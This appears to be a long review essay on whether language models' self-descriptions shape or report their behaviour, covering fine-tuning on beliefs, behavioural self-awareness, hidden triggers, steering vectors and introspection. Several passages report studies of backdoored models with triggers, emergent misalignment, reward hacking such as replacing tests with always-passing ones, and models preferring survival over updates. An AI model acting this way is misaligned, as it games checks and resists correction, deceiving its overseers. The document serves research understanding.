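A model can also learn to talk as if it had a certain view of itself without stating that view. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) predicted the effects of such learning from the theory of Aaron Beck, whose work is the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy. Beck held that core beliefs such as "I am incapable" influence a person's immediate thoughts, what they notice, how they explain events and whether they try.

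The researchers had a language model write brief reactions to everyday situations, such as a late bus, as someone who held each of six beliefs about themselves: that they were worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposite of each. They then trained a separate adapter for each belief on each of ten open models, using about 343 reactions per belief. Words that name the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the reactions, so the models learned mostly from reactions that presuppose a self-description.

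Wu and colleagues then gave the models a questionnaire with 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one per belief, and recorded which reply the model gave the highest probability. They concentrated on kinds of question the training hadn't covered, such as how the model would cope with a problem or why something had happened. Before training, the models chose the relevant belief 17% of the time on average, the rate expected by chance. Training raised this by 14 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model. Training on neutral reactions to the same situations didn't have this effect.

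The questionnaire still measures a model's self-description. A better test of conduct used factual questions with "I don't know" added to the possible answers. Without that option, the "incapable" and "capable" versions of a model answered about the same number of questions correctly. On questions that both could answer correctly, the incapable version gave "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as the capable version did. In one Llama model, the probabilities were 9.8% for the incapable version and 3.1% for the capable one.

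The models don't seem to have copied this from the training text. The phrase "I don't know" appeared in only 4 of the 343 "incapable" reactions. It appeared in 5 of the "worthless" reactions, which had a smaller effect on this test. Wu and colleagues also predicted the result from Beck's theory before they ran the test. But they expected models with negative beliefs to accept unfair divisions more readily in a negotiation, and the models with positive beliefs did so instead.

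To find out whether the effects depended on fine-tuning, Wu and colleagues put the belief in the prompts of models that had not been fine-tuned. They tried a single sentence stating the belief, a longer description of a person who holds it, and that description with examples. Some version of the prompt reproduced the effect on behaviour in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. Both exceptions were in Qwen3-8B, where fine-tuning raised the rate of "I don't know" answers by 16 points and the prompts raised it by about 2. But one sentence in the prompt made all four models they tested 21 to 34 points more likely to give up on hard problems, a bigger effect than fine-tuning had.

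Wu and colleagues conclude that the belief changes behaviour however the model acquires it. Their result with a single sentence in the prompt supports this conclusion, because the sentence contains a self-description and no examples. But a sentence in a prompt can also work as an instruction to play a role, and in other experiments personas in prompts have changed a model's answers without changing its behaviour.

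### How much of the effect is about the self

Wu and colleagues ran a comparison that could isolate a self-attribution. They trained some models on the same reactions presented as the thoughts of someone named Sam, and rewrote the questionnaire to ask about Sam, or about a stranger named Jordan.

Training three models on reactions written as their own replies shifted their questionnaire scores by 19 to 22 points, and training them on Sam's thoughts shifted the scores by 15 to 17. With either training set, the models' judgements about themselves, Sam and Jordan changed by similar amounts, differing by at most 2.4 points. So a model that had learned to react as an incapable person also came to predict such reactions from a stranger.

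Wu and colleagues accept that what the models learned applied to other people too. They correctly emphasise that the training worked better when the model produced the reactions as its own replies, but a general tendency toward a certain kind of thought would be enough to explain most of the shift, without any self-attribution. Their correction for how probable each reply was after the prompt "Say something" also supports this reading. It reduced the shift in one Llama model from about 22 points to 6, and the remaining shift was no longer specific to the trained belief.

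These results don't show what caused the extra "I don't know" answers. Researchers could investigate by giving the factual questions to the models trained on Sam's thoughts. If those models also answered "I don't know" to questions they could answer correctly, a belief about themselves would be an unlikely explanation.

### Whether the choices are only more talk

A critic could say that all these tests measure only what models say. Writing "I approve" in response to a plan has no consequences for a model, and a model that has learned a definition of itself may be working out which answer fits that definition. Hao and Ho let their models write out their reasoning before answering, so a model could recall the definition and apply it. The self-description would then help cause the answer, but only on questions that almost explicitly prompt the model to use it.

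Hao and Ho largely concede the point. All their scenarios were hypothetical, no model had tools or access to its own weights, and they say they did not test whether the preferences "carry over into behavior outside these scenarios". But they argue that the models' choices went well beyond anything in the dialogues and that the results were broadly consistent across five models.

An older experiment gives a better answer to the critic. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained models on descriptions of seven made-up chatbots, including the German-speaking Pangolin. They then asked an ordinary question, such as what the weather was like, and had the model answer as one of the chatbots. The model couldn't write out any reasoning, and neither the question nor the instructions mentioned German. Answering in German is doing what the description says, which is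 different from agreeing with it, and has nothing to do with the chatbot's survival.

This worked only when the training data described each chatbot in many different ways. With 300 paraphrases of each description, the models performed well above the untrained rate of 2%, even without a demonstration from any other chatbot. When the researchers repeated the same sentences instead, accuracy was close to zero, so a model can be trained on a description many times without learning to act on it. German is also an easy case, because nothing stops a model that can already speak it from doing so.

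*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, comes closest to providing evidence from real work. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The researchers trained models on documents about a fictional world in which Claude often does this, or one in which it never does. The documents discussed the behaviour without demonstrating it. The models then worked on requests that involved several files, some of which tempted them to exaggerate or mislead.

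Training a small Claude model on the documents about a Claude that cheats raised its rate of reward hacking from 4.1% to 7.2%, while training on the other documents lowered it to 2.9%. The model's written reasoning changed proportionally more. It discussed maximising its reward in 0.1% of responses before training and in 4.5% after training on the documents about cheating.

Hu and colleagues also gave the model programming problems along with the code that would grade its answers. A flaw in that code let the model cheat in the most blatant way, by replacing the test with one that always passes. Training on about 150 million tokens of text on how Claude cheats raised attempts only from 0.02% to 0.09% of cases, and 0.03% succeeded. More realistic later training brought the rate back to zero or close to it.

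Effects on choices may be larger when documents show AI systems acting. *Alignment Pretraining (2026)* reports that documents depicting good or bad conduct by AI systems changed which of two actions a model chose in high-stakes scenarios. But these documents are closer to demonstrations than to self-descriptions.

### From survival to honesty

Even if the choices in Hao and Ho's experiment are real preferences, they concern survival, where a self-description is bound to matter. A model needs some idea of what it is to judge whether an update would destroy it. Reasons to survive, like reasons to keep a promise, refer to the agent, while reasons to be honest usually don't.

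The "I don't know" result falls in between. Someone who believes she often gets things wrong has a reason to withhold an answer, so her belief about her ability is a sensible premise for that decision. "I am honest" isn't normally a premise for telling the truth, though it could add a motive, as Velleman's theory predicts for a person who wants to act in character. None of these experiments tested for such a motive.

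A closer test would apply Hao and Ho's method to a trait. The experimenter would train a model on many varied statements that it is honest, with no examples of honest answers and no explanation of what honesty requires, then see whether it admits mistakes when lying would help it finish a task. The risk experiment with declarative constitutions didn't test this, because the student never saw the declaration.

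### Enough to change conduct, or needed for it

If a model became more honest after training only on "I am honest", that would show that the description is enough to change conduct, at least in that model, but not that honest conduct requires a description. People may cook more often after someone tells them they're good at it, but plenty of people cook every day without ever having thought about whether they're good.

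In the toy model from earlier, the amount of gambling is B = T + cD + e′. If c is 0.5, raising the self-description D by 2 raises B by 1. A successful experiment of this kind would find such an increase. But a model with no self-description can still gamble more than a model with a strong one, even though raising D would increase gambling in both. Ignoring the noise e′, a model with T = 3 and D = 0 has B = 3, while one with T = 0 and D = 4 has B = 2.

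*Out-of-Context Abduction (2025)* contains a small real example. The researchers trained one model on descriptions of several characters, including one called Axolotl, which prefers words that begin with a vowel. They then trained it in rounds on examples of that behaviour, and trained a second model on the examples alone. After four rounds, on average, half of the words in the first model's answers began with a vowel. The second model took seven rounds to reach the same level. Training on the description wasn't necessary for learning the behaviour, but it made learning faster, as Li and colleagues also found with their documents about a model's values.

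Descriptions could have this kind of lasting influence even when they have little effect on conduct at first. In another experiment by Hu and colleagues, supervised training left all the models reasoning very little about reward. When the researchers then rewarded cheating in a simple environment, this reasoning increased much more in the models that had earlier been trained on text about a cheating Claude than in the others.

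To find out whether a model needs a self-description, an experimenter has to remove it. One approach is to adapt the rigged personality quiz to change what a reliably honest model believes about its own honesty, leave everything else alone, and see whether the model starts to lie. If it did, the result would be hard to interpret, because believing "I am dishonest" could cause the model to lie even if believing "I am honest" had never caused it to tell the truth. Removing the model's opinion of its honesty would be a better test than reversing it, but that is much harder to do by training on sentences.

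## Experiments that train only behaviour and then ask for a description

The opposite kind of experiment trains a model on a behaviour without describing it, then asks the model for a description. Bozoukov and colleagues made the lottery model this way, following a design that *Tell me about yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025) introduced. That paper studies what it calls behavioural self-awareness, a model's ability to describe a behaviour it has learned when its training data didn't describe the behaviour and the prompt neither describes it nor gives examples of it.

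These conditions rule out easier ways to answer correctly. A model whose training examples called the lottery "risky" could repeat the word, and a model with its last 50 choices in the prompt could infer the pattern from them, as any reader could. The definition doesn't concern consciousness or specify how the model arrives at its description, so a model can have behavioural self-awareness with or without a self-attribution.

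### Out-of-context reasoning

Behavioural self-awareness is a special case of out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses what it learned in fine-tuning to answer a prompt that looks nothing like the fine-tuning examples. The reasoning is called out-of-context because the evidence for the answer isn't in the prompt.

Wang and colleagues repeated two experiments that Treutlein and colleagues had devised. In the first, the training data gives distances and compass directions between "City 12345" and known cities, and the model later has to name the city. One distance leaves a circle of possible cities, so the model has to combine many training examples, which it never sees together in a prompt. In the second, the model learns to predict the outputs of an unnamed function, such as 3x + 2, and then has to describe the function.

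Neither answer is about the model, so a model evidently doesn't need to represent itself to state a pattern that its training examples only implied. The same skill, applied to a different pattern, could produce "I am risk-seeking".

The skill also depends on which layers have adapters. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, almost completely failed at both descriptions when it had adapters on every layer. With an adapter on one well-chosen layer, it did much better on the function and somewhat better on the city. Wang and colleagues think the larger adapters fitted their training examples too closely.

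### Lotteries, insecure code and a word game

Betley and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for the risk experiment. *Interim Research Report*, a forum post about the work on Gemma 3 12B, gives the total as 288 and quotes one question, which offers a choice between a meme that will certainly get 100 likes and one that will get either 1,000 or none. The model must answer with a single letter, and the risky option is sometimes A and sometimes B.

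One copy of a model learns to choose the risky option every time, and another copy learns to choose the safe one. Comparing the two is the main control, because both copies see the same questions in training and in the later interview. If the interview alone led models to call themselves "risk-seeking", both copies would do so.

In the second experiment, the model learns to write code with security flaws, and the experimenter then asks it how secure its code is. Betley and colleagues report that one such model answered, "The code I write is insecure."

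The third experiment uses a game called Make Me Say. The model has to get the other player to say a certain word, such as "ring", without saying it first and without letting the player guess the word. After training, the experimenter asks the model which word it tries to make users say. This behaviour is harder to describe than a taste for risk, because it is a plan carried out over a whole conversation.

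Betley and colleagues found that models could describe all three behaviours. When the researchers trained a model to behave differently as different characters and then asked about each one, its descriptions were largely correct. A general shift toward risk doesn't easily explain this result, because such a shift should affect every character.

### Triggers that models rarely name

A model can also learn to take risks only when a message contains a certain phrase, called a trigger. Betley and colleagues asked such models whether their behaviour depended on some unusual feature of the message, without including the trigger in the question. The control was a model that had seen the same phrases in training, but the phrases were unrelated to the choices. Models with a real trigger sometimes correctly reported that they had one, but they couldn't identify it.

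One explanation for a model's failure to name its trigger is the reversal curse: a model that learns to continue A with B often can't produce A when given B. Training teaches the model to make risky choices after the trigger, but naming the trigger requires going from the behaviour back to the trigger. Betley and colleagues therefore added reversed examples, in which the response comes first and the model has to produce the message that led to it. Larger models such as GPT-4o could then sometimes produce the trigger. This is weaker evidence of self-awareness, though, because the model has practised writing the trigger.

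Smaller models have done worse. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters triggers that made them comply with harmful requests or write insecure code. They asked the models to name the trigger and scored each guess from 0 to 1 by how many words it shared with the real one. The score was 0 without reversed examples. With them, the best of 200 guesses averaged 0.02 for one model and 0.042 for the other. The models learned to name their triggers only after further reinforcement learning, which rewarded guesses that set off the behaviour when tested.

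Gemma 3 12B also failed at the easier task of detecting that a trigger exists. In the first attempt that *Interim Research Report* describes, the original model and the control claimed to have a trigger more often than the models that had one. In a second attempt, which followed Betley and colleagues' setup more closely, the control claimed a trigger less often, but the original model still claimed one as often as the models that had it. The forum post suggests that Gemma may be too small or that the earlier success was partly luck. The trigger results are the least secure part of *Tell me about yourself*.

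### Newer models and broader self-descriptions

The results for risk and insecure code have held up better, but models' self-descriptions are less reliable when they are broader than the behaviour trained. Models trained on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, often become harmful in other ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether models' self-descriptions reflect this. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code.

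The study scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, using the worst of ten answers to each of 320 provocative prompts. It measured self-description by asking the model, in four formats, whether it was, for example, harmless or harmful. In one format, the model had to answer an unrelated question in one of two languages, depending on which trait it had.

| Training | Harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
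| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Then correct answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The untrained models averaged 0.07 for harmfulness. Across 15 models, the rank correlation between harmfulness and self-rating was 0.79. Nobody trained these models on descriptions of themselves, so the training on answers must have changed their self-ratings. This counts against separate learning. But after retraining on correct trivia answers, the two smaller models went back to describing themselves as fairly harmless while still giving many harmful answers.

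Self-descriptions can look even less accurate in models trained on code. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen 2.5 32B on insecure code, then showed it descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled. It chose the aligned one in every run, even though it gave at least one harmful answer in ten tries on 65% of the test questions. Models trained on risky financial advice chose the misaligned one almost every time.

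This is consistent with the findings of Betley and colleagues, who asked about the security of the code. A model can learn to say that its code is insecure without concluding that it is a bad AI, just as a careless driver may admit to speeding but not to being a bad person. Success on a question close to the training is therefore weak evidence of success on broader questions.

### How one vector can do so much

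Wang and colleagues found evidence that a risk-trained adapter adds a roughly constant steering vector. They took a rank-64 adapter on layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B and recorded what it added to the activations at 20 tokens of a training question and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about a naval chase involving Admiral Nelson. They compared the 40 vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Almost every pair had a similarity close to 1 or −1, so the adapter added vectors along roughly one direction across both texts, although its rank allowed up to 64 independent directions.

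It may seem odd that adding the same vector everywhere could make a model choose A in one question and B in the next. The explanation probably lies in attention, the part of the network that determines how much each earlier token affects the current one. Ignoring some details, the attention score between the current token, with activations h, and an earlier token j, with activations hⱼ, is

(Qh) · (Khⱼ)

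where Q and K are tables of weights. Adding a vector v to h changes the score to

(Qh) · (Khⱼ) + (Qv) · (Khⱼ)

The second term depends on the earlier token, so the same v can have different effects in different texts. If v increases attention to signs of risk, it can point the model to the lottery wherever the lottery appears in the question.

Wang and colleagues offer this kind of explanation for a more surprising result. They trained a single vector that made the model take risks only when a trigger was present, even though they added the vector to every input. With the vector added, the model responded correctly on about 100% of new examples of the same kind. When they restored the original model's values of Qh at the last token in every layer, the trigger no longer worked. The evidence is preliminary, but a similar mechanism could help explain how Betley and colleagues' models kept characters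 separate, since a character's name, like the trigger, is an earlier token.

### The smallest adapter that works

Bozoukov and colleagues used an adapter of rank 1. In the formula for an adapted layer, (W + sBA)x, this makes A a single row of numbers and B a single column. The adapter therefore adds sB(Ax), where Ax is one number and s is 256. The size and sign of this addition depend on the text, but it always lies along B. Rank 1 guarantees this, whereas with rank 64 it was an empirical finding that the change lay along one line. One line was enough for risk, as mentioned earlier, and for insecure code.

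They also replaced the adapter with two kinds of steering vector. For the first, they recorded the difference the adapter made at each of the last 20 tokens,

Δhᵢ = h(adapter)ᵢ − h(base)ᵢ

and took the first principal component, the direction along which these differences vary most. For the second, they used no adapter. They searched for the vector v that minimised

L(v) = −log P(Y₊ | X; v)

where X is a training prompt and Y₊ is the wanted response, for example the letter of the risky option. This vector is optimised only on examples of the behaviour.

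The table gives the share of answers that described the trained behaviour correctly. The researchers used Gemma-2-9B for risk, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B for code and Gemma-2-27B for two versions of the word game.

| Method | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapters, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
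| Principal component | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Optimised vector | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The rank-1 scores are for whichever layer did best, so they are slightly inflated. More importantly, Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that one vector recovers nearly all of the fine-tuning's "behavioral effect", but every number in the table measures what the models say. The table doesn't measure whether a model with the vector also picks lotteries or writes insecure code.

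They also compared the risk vectors with vectors for insecure code, this time training both in the same Qwen model. Cosine similarities ranged from −0.27 to 0.19. The risk vectors still scored between 0.92 and 1.00 after losing everything they shared with a code vector, and they raised correct answers about code to only about 0.2. So no single "self-awareness" vector makes a model describe whatever it has learned.

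Low similarity is less informative than it looks, though, because even the vectors that Wang and colleagues trained for the same function, from different random starting points, were not very similar to one another. Low similarity also doesn't count for or against a self-attribution. If the base model already represents itself, training on risk has to add only the risk, and training on insecure code has to add only the insecurity. The two vectors could then be unrelated even if both were attached to the same representation of the model.

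### Whether the vector also makes the choices

The reporting account requires the same state to cause both the choices and the description. If the vector changed only the description, something else would have to explain why the model takes lotteries.

Wang and colleagues' paper doesn't quite settle this. For the model trained on risky or safe choices, its graphs show how well the model identifies itself as risky or safe. It gives figures for the vector's effect on new choices only for the trigger task, where the model made the right choices but failed to report the trigger.

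In *Interim Research Report*, the researchers held out a fifth of the 288 questions, or about 58. With adapters on all layers, the model chose as trained in about 97% of them, and it did about as well with an adapter on just one layer, for many of the middle layers. A steering vector trained directly at layer 22 scored higher than the adapter on that layer. The researchers also added the vector they had extracted from the adapter at different layers while the model answered four sets of ten questions. The vector shifted the model's choices and its self-descriptions at roughly the same layers.

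For this model and this trait, one vector changes both the behaviour and the description. The comparison of layers is weaker evidence that they share a mechanism, because separate mechanisms can use the same layer and the test had only ten questions.

Results from models that have not been fine-tuned are mixed. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) derives vectors from a model's own risky decisions and reports that they also change how it judges risks and what it writes about them. The choice-based vectors of Kocielnik and colleagues, described earlier, barely changed questionnaire answers, but they came only from card-turning and balloon-pumping tasks. The 288 training questions cover a much wider range of topics, and a vector that has to work for memes as well as money may have to capture something more general than a tendency to turn over another card, though nobody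 has tested this explanation.

### Three readings of "I am risk-seeking"

A vector that makes the lottery model call itself risk-seeking could represent risk in general, with the self-description as a by-product. It could also represent the model as a risk-taker, in which case a self-attribution guides both the choices and the answer. Or it could simply make words like "risk" more likely, so that the model outputs them when asked for one word.

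| Reading | Choices between lettered options | Questions without "you" | Predictions about a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| General concept | Shift | Shift | Shift toward risk |
| Self-attribution | Shift | Shift little | Shift little |
| Bias toward a word | Don't shift | Shift | Shift only when the answer is that word |

A bias toward a word such as "risk" can't explain the model's choices. The trained answers were letters in random order, so making "risk" more likely wouldn't have helped the model choose between A and B. The bias could still explain the model's description of itself, while some other effect of the vector explains the choices. Numerical ratings are a partial check on this, and the risk-trained models pass it. But the tokens nearest to the safety vector in Wang and colleagues' model include several words for "less" and "reduction", in English, Chinese and Kannada. A vector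 that means "less" could make a model pick the smaller sure payment and also give itself a low number for risk. An experimenter could test this by reversing the scale, so that 100 meant completely cautious.

The best evidence on self-attribution comes from one of the four sets of questions in *Interim Research Report*. The researchers removed the word "you" from the questions about the model's character, making them about risk in general. The vector's effect changed little. If the vector worked by giving the model information about itself, its effect should have been much weaker on questions that weren't about the model.

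The researchers also gave Gemma the questions as plain text, without the usual conversation markers, because with them it tends to reply that it is a language model and has no personality. In plain text, it isn't obvious that "you" refers to the Assistant.

The failures with triggers support the same conclusion. A stronger concept of risk would lead a model to say "risk-seeking", but not "I take risks only when I see a certain phrase." Something close to this happened in Gemma, where the vector produced the conditional behaviour almost perfectly but the model couldn't report the condition. If larger models really can detect their triggers, they must have learned more than a shift toward risk.

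*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the same results differently, arguing that a model uses an at least partly introspective mechanism when it reports a taste for risk that it acquired through a steering vector. In one sense the model must be using its internal state, because the prompt doesn't contain the answer. But the vector may change the report in the same way as it changes a choice, by making the riskier answer more likely, in which case the model doesn't have to inspect anything.

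For risk, the general concept is the most likely of the three readings, though the evidence comes mainly from one 12-billion-parameter model, and nobody has tested whether its vector also changes the model's answers about a stranger's choices. Wu and colleagues' models gave much the same answers about Sam and Jordan as about themselves, which suggests that it would. If this reading is right, the lottery model would gamble just as much if it had no representation of its own character.

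A model may well have a concept of risk before training, but existing concepts can't fully explain how models describe every trained trait. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make decisions using randomly generated weights for the attributes of each option. The models could then report the weights accurately without seeing their own choices, though they couldn't have had a concept for those random numbers before the training.

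*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) repeated the experiment with models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and found clear signs that they could report the random preferences only at 32 billion. Even at that size, they learned to choose before they learned to report. Between two points in one model's training, its score for choices rose only modestly, to 0.92, while its score for faithful reports rose sharply, to 0.83. When the researchers switched off the adapter one layer at a time, the later version was affected five or six layers earlier than the first. They suggest that the model could report its preferences only once training had moved the state behind them to the right place in the network. That fits the reporting account, since the state was producing good choices before the model could describe it.

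## Acting on a trait that the model cannot or does not report

The 32-billion-parameter model that learned random preferences made good choices well before it could describe those preferences. If a model can act on a preference that it can't describe, then acting on it doesn't require a description, although it may require an internal state that the description would have referred to. A missing report doesn't show that this state is absent, because the model may be unable to report it or may have learned during training to conceal it.

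### How a true report can have the wrong cause

A self-report is faithful if it matches what the model does. The number on the thermostat's display was both faithful and grounded, because it matched the setting that controls the heating and was caused by it. Suppose the display is just a sticker on which the factory printed "20", and the owner happens to keep the dial at 20. The number is still faithful, but it isn't grounded, because it would stay the same if the owner turned the dial to 15. A working display that always shows two degrees too many is grounded but not faithful, because the setting causes the number but doesn't match it.

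A model's report of a trait can be trained separately from the behavior it describes. For example, a developer might train a model to choose lotteries over sure payments and separately train it to write "I take risks." That sentence is true at first, but if the developer later retrains only the choices, the model may still write it while choosing the sure payment every time. Similarly, the charter model kept endorsing its charter after its conduct had changed.

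Anyone can check whether a report is faithful by comparing it with the model's choices. To check whether it is grounded, an experimenter must find out what produces the choices and whether the same thing produces the report. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* reserves "introspection" for reports that are both faithful and grounded.

### Learning Macbeth's taste in condos

Common sense can make a model's report match its behavior even when the report isn't based on whatever produced that behavior. For example, a model that picks the quieter of two hotels and then claims to value quiet may have learned both responses from ordinary text about hotels. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Self-Interpretability* by giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini random preferences.

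They made up 100 shoppers, including a Macbeth who is always choosing between condos and a Thor who is always choosing between refrigerators. Each kind of product has five attributes, and each shopper has a random weight between −100 and 100 for every attribute. The value of an option is

U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where each w is a weight and each x is the attribute's value, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If condos range from 500 to 2,500 square feet, for example, one with 2,300 square feet has x = 0.9 for floor area. The shopper chooses whichever option has the higher U. Here is one choice with invented numbers.

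| Attribute | Macbeth's weight | Condo A | Condo B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | −60 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −54 | −18 |
| Ceiling height | 80 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 16 | 48 |
| Natural light | 20 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 14 | 8 |
| Quiet | −40 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −20 | −8 |
| Walkability | 10 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | | | | −40 | 33 |

Most buyers would prefer A, which is larger, brighter and quieter, but Macbeth takes B because he loves high ceilings and dislikes space. The models were trained on 50 choices like this for each shopper, 5,000 in all. The right answer was always "A" or "B", and the shoppers' preference weights never appeared in the training text.

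The researchers then had the models make new choices and calculated which weights best explained them. These learned weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers showed the models two options and asked how heavily they weighted each attribute. They didn't ask which option the models preferred, so the models couldn't infer the weights from their own answers. The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 and 0.50. For copies of the models without this training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common-sense guessing explains very little of the result.

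A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for a little under a third of the variation in the learned weights. Some of the rest is probably estimation error, but the reports left out much of what guided the choices.

The models could have reported more than they did at first. When Plunkett and colleagues trained them to state the correct weights for half of the shoppers, the correlation for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. This training contained nothing about the shoppers in the test, so the models must have made better use of what they had already learned. Some of the gain may have come from learning how to use the scale. The training also raised the correlation for 100 new shoppers whose preferences nobody had trained, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini.

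Plunkett and colleagues found that the models' reports are moderately faithful, but their experiment doesn't show whether the reports are grounded. They point out that training on choices might have made the models tend to state the right weights as a side effect, without any "looking inward", and they don't claim that the models introspect.

### Choosing well and reporting badly

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* moved the experiment to open Qwen3 models, using adapters to teach them the preferences of 100 characters. The researchers measured how closely the weights behind a model's choices matched the intended weights, and how closely its reports matched its choices.

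They saved copies of the 32-billion-parameter model during training. At checkpoint 1000, its choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. By checkpoint 3000, these correlations had risen to the 0.92 and 0.83 mentioned earlier. The earlier copy could choose a washing machine for Gregor Samsa much as he would have, but its description of his tastes poorly predicted its choices.

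The smaller models never got past this stage, although all of them reached about 0.9 for choices. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, reports ended up negatively correlated with choices, so predicting the choices from the reports would have been less accurate than guessing. A model might, for example, keep choosing small condos for Macbeth but report that he liked large ones. The researchers can't explain the negative correlations.

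Most of the models described their choices more accurately than chance before they learned random preferences. The researchers suggest that common sense guided both the choices and the descriptions. Training then gave the models new reasons for choosing, but their reports did not change to match.

The success at 32 billion parameters should be read with some caution because the researchers tried 15 training setups and kept the one with the best average of choices and reports. It shows that faithful reports can emerge from training on choices, but not that they usually do. The researchers also tried 15 setups with two sizes of Google's newer Gemma 4 models. Good reports appeared only in the 31-billion-parameter version, and only in some runs. In the other runs where the model chose well, the match between its reports and its choices was 0.3 or less. The delay between choosing and reporting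 didn't appear in Gemma. Its reports either improved along with its choices or stayed poor.

### Storing a preference where the words can reach it

To find out where a preference sits in the network, the researchers removed the adapter's contribution to the first layer, then to the first two layers, and so on through all 64, checking the model's choices and reports each time. They also did this from the last layer backward. If removing the adapter's contribution to the first 30 layers has little effect on the choices but removing it from the first 45 ruins them, most of the preference must lie in layers 31 to 45. This test placed checkpoint 3000's preferences five or six layers earlier than checkpoint 1000's.

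The researchers hypothesize that the earlier position let the model's existing machinery for putting things into words use the preferences. The network runs its layers in order, so a process in layer 20 can't use what layer 30 adds. A preference stored in a late layer could still change whether the model chooses "A" or "B", but whatever process turns preferences into descriptions would already have run.

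Comparing two checkpoints is weak evidence for this, because the later one also had more training of every kind. A second experiment tests it more directly. The 14-billion-parameter model has 40 layers, and its reports were poor when the adapter covered all of them. When the researchers trained new adapters on only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, the reports became much more faithful, and the choices still correlated with the intended weights at 0.75 or higher. To check whether the reports improved only because the adapters were smaller, they also froze the early layers and trained only the later ones. The correlation between reports and choices was then about zero or below. So, at least in this model, where training stores a preference affects whether the model can report it.

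Written reasoning might get around the obstacle, since every token that a model writes goes back in at the first layer. When the researchers let the saved copies of the 32-billion-parameter model reason before answering, the reports matched the choices fairly well throughout training, without the early collapse. This was a single run, though, and reasoning may have made the early choices more conventional and therefore easier to describe. Still, a model that can't report a preference in an immediate answer may be able to report it after reasoning.

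### Whether the same weights do both jobs

If the reports at checkpoint 3000 are grounded, the same parts of the network should matter for choosing and for reporting. The researchers tested this with 32 pairs of small adapters. Each pair learned the preferences of one new character, with one adapter built on checkpoint 1000 and the other on checkpoint 3000. The researchers kept only pairs in which both models chose well but one reported badly (below 0.3) and the other very well (above 0.9).

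They then gradually increased each adapter's strength from zero and estimated how much each part of it contributed to the change in the model's answers. They did this separately for choices and reports, which gave two lists of contributions for each adapter. The average cosine similarity between the lists was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. In the faithful models, layer 38 was the most important for both tasks. In the unfaithful models, it was the most important for reports, but layer 49 was the most important for choices. This may mean that the unfaithful models' reports depended on a layer where the preference wasn't stored.

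These scores are estimates, so the researchers also intervened on the network. They kept only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest, and tested the model on the other task. The faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the unfaithful ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. This is good evidence, obtained without reading the reports, that the faithful reports are at least partly grounded. Like the order of learning, it also supports the reporting account.

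The measure works much better for groups than for single models. Scores among the faithful models varied widely and overlapped with those of the unfaithful ones. The researchers suggest that a faithful model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives true reports through a separate mechanism. Within checkpoint 1000, the similarity for a character hardly predicted how well the model reported that character's preferences (correlation about 0.2).

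### Macbeth's preferences or the model's own

One objection is that none of these preferences belongs to the model. The prompt includes the words "Imagine you are" and a character's name, so the model may have learned facts about Macbeth, as a personal shopper learns a client's tastes. A preference for high ceilings that disappears when the name in the prompt changes is hardly a trait. Even the untrained preferences that Plunkett and colleagues measured were the models' guesses about what someone like Jean Valjean would choose.

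If the persona selection model is right, the objection is weaker, because the Assistant is a character too. But a trained model seems to treat the Assistant differently from other characters. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, used a method that lists the words a model's activations make it more likely to say at some point. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 played another character, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked near the top of the list at the start of its turn. They didn't when it answered as Claude, or in the base model. The trained network therefore represents that it is playing a part, so it may well store Macbeth's tastes differently from the Assistant's traits.

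The point about layers should also apply to a model's own preferences, since a late layer can't pass anything back to an earlier one. A model could therefore have a trait that guides its choices from a layer its descriptions of itself can't use.

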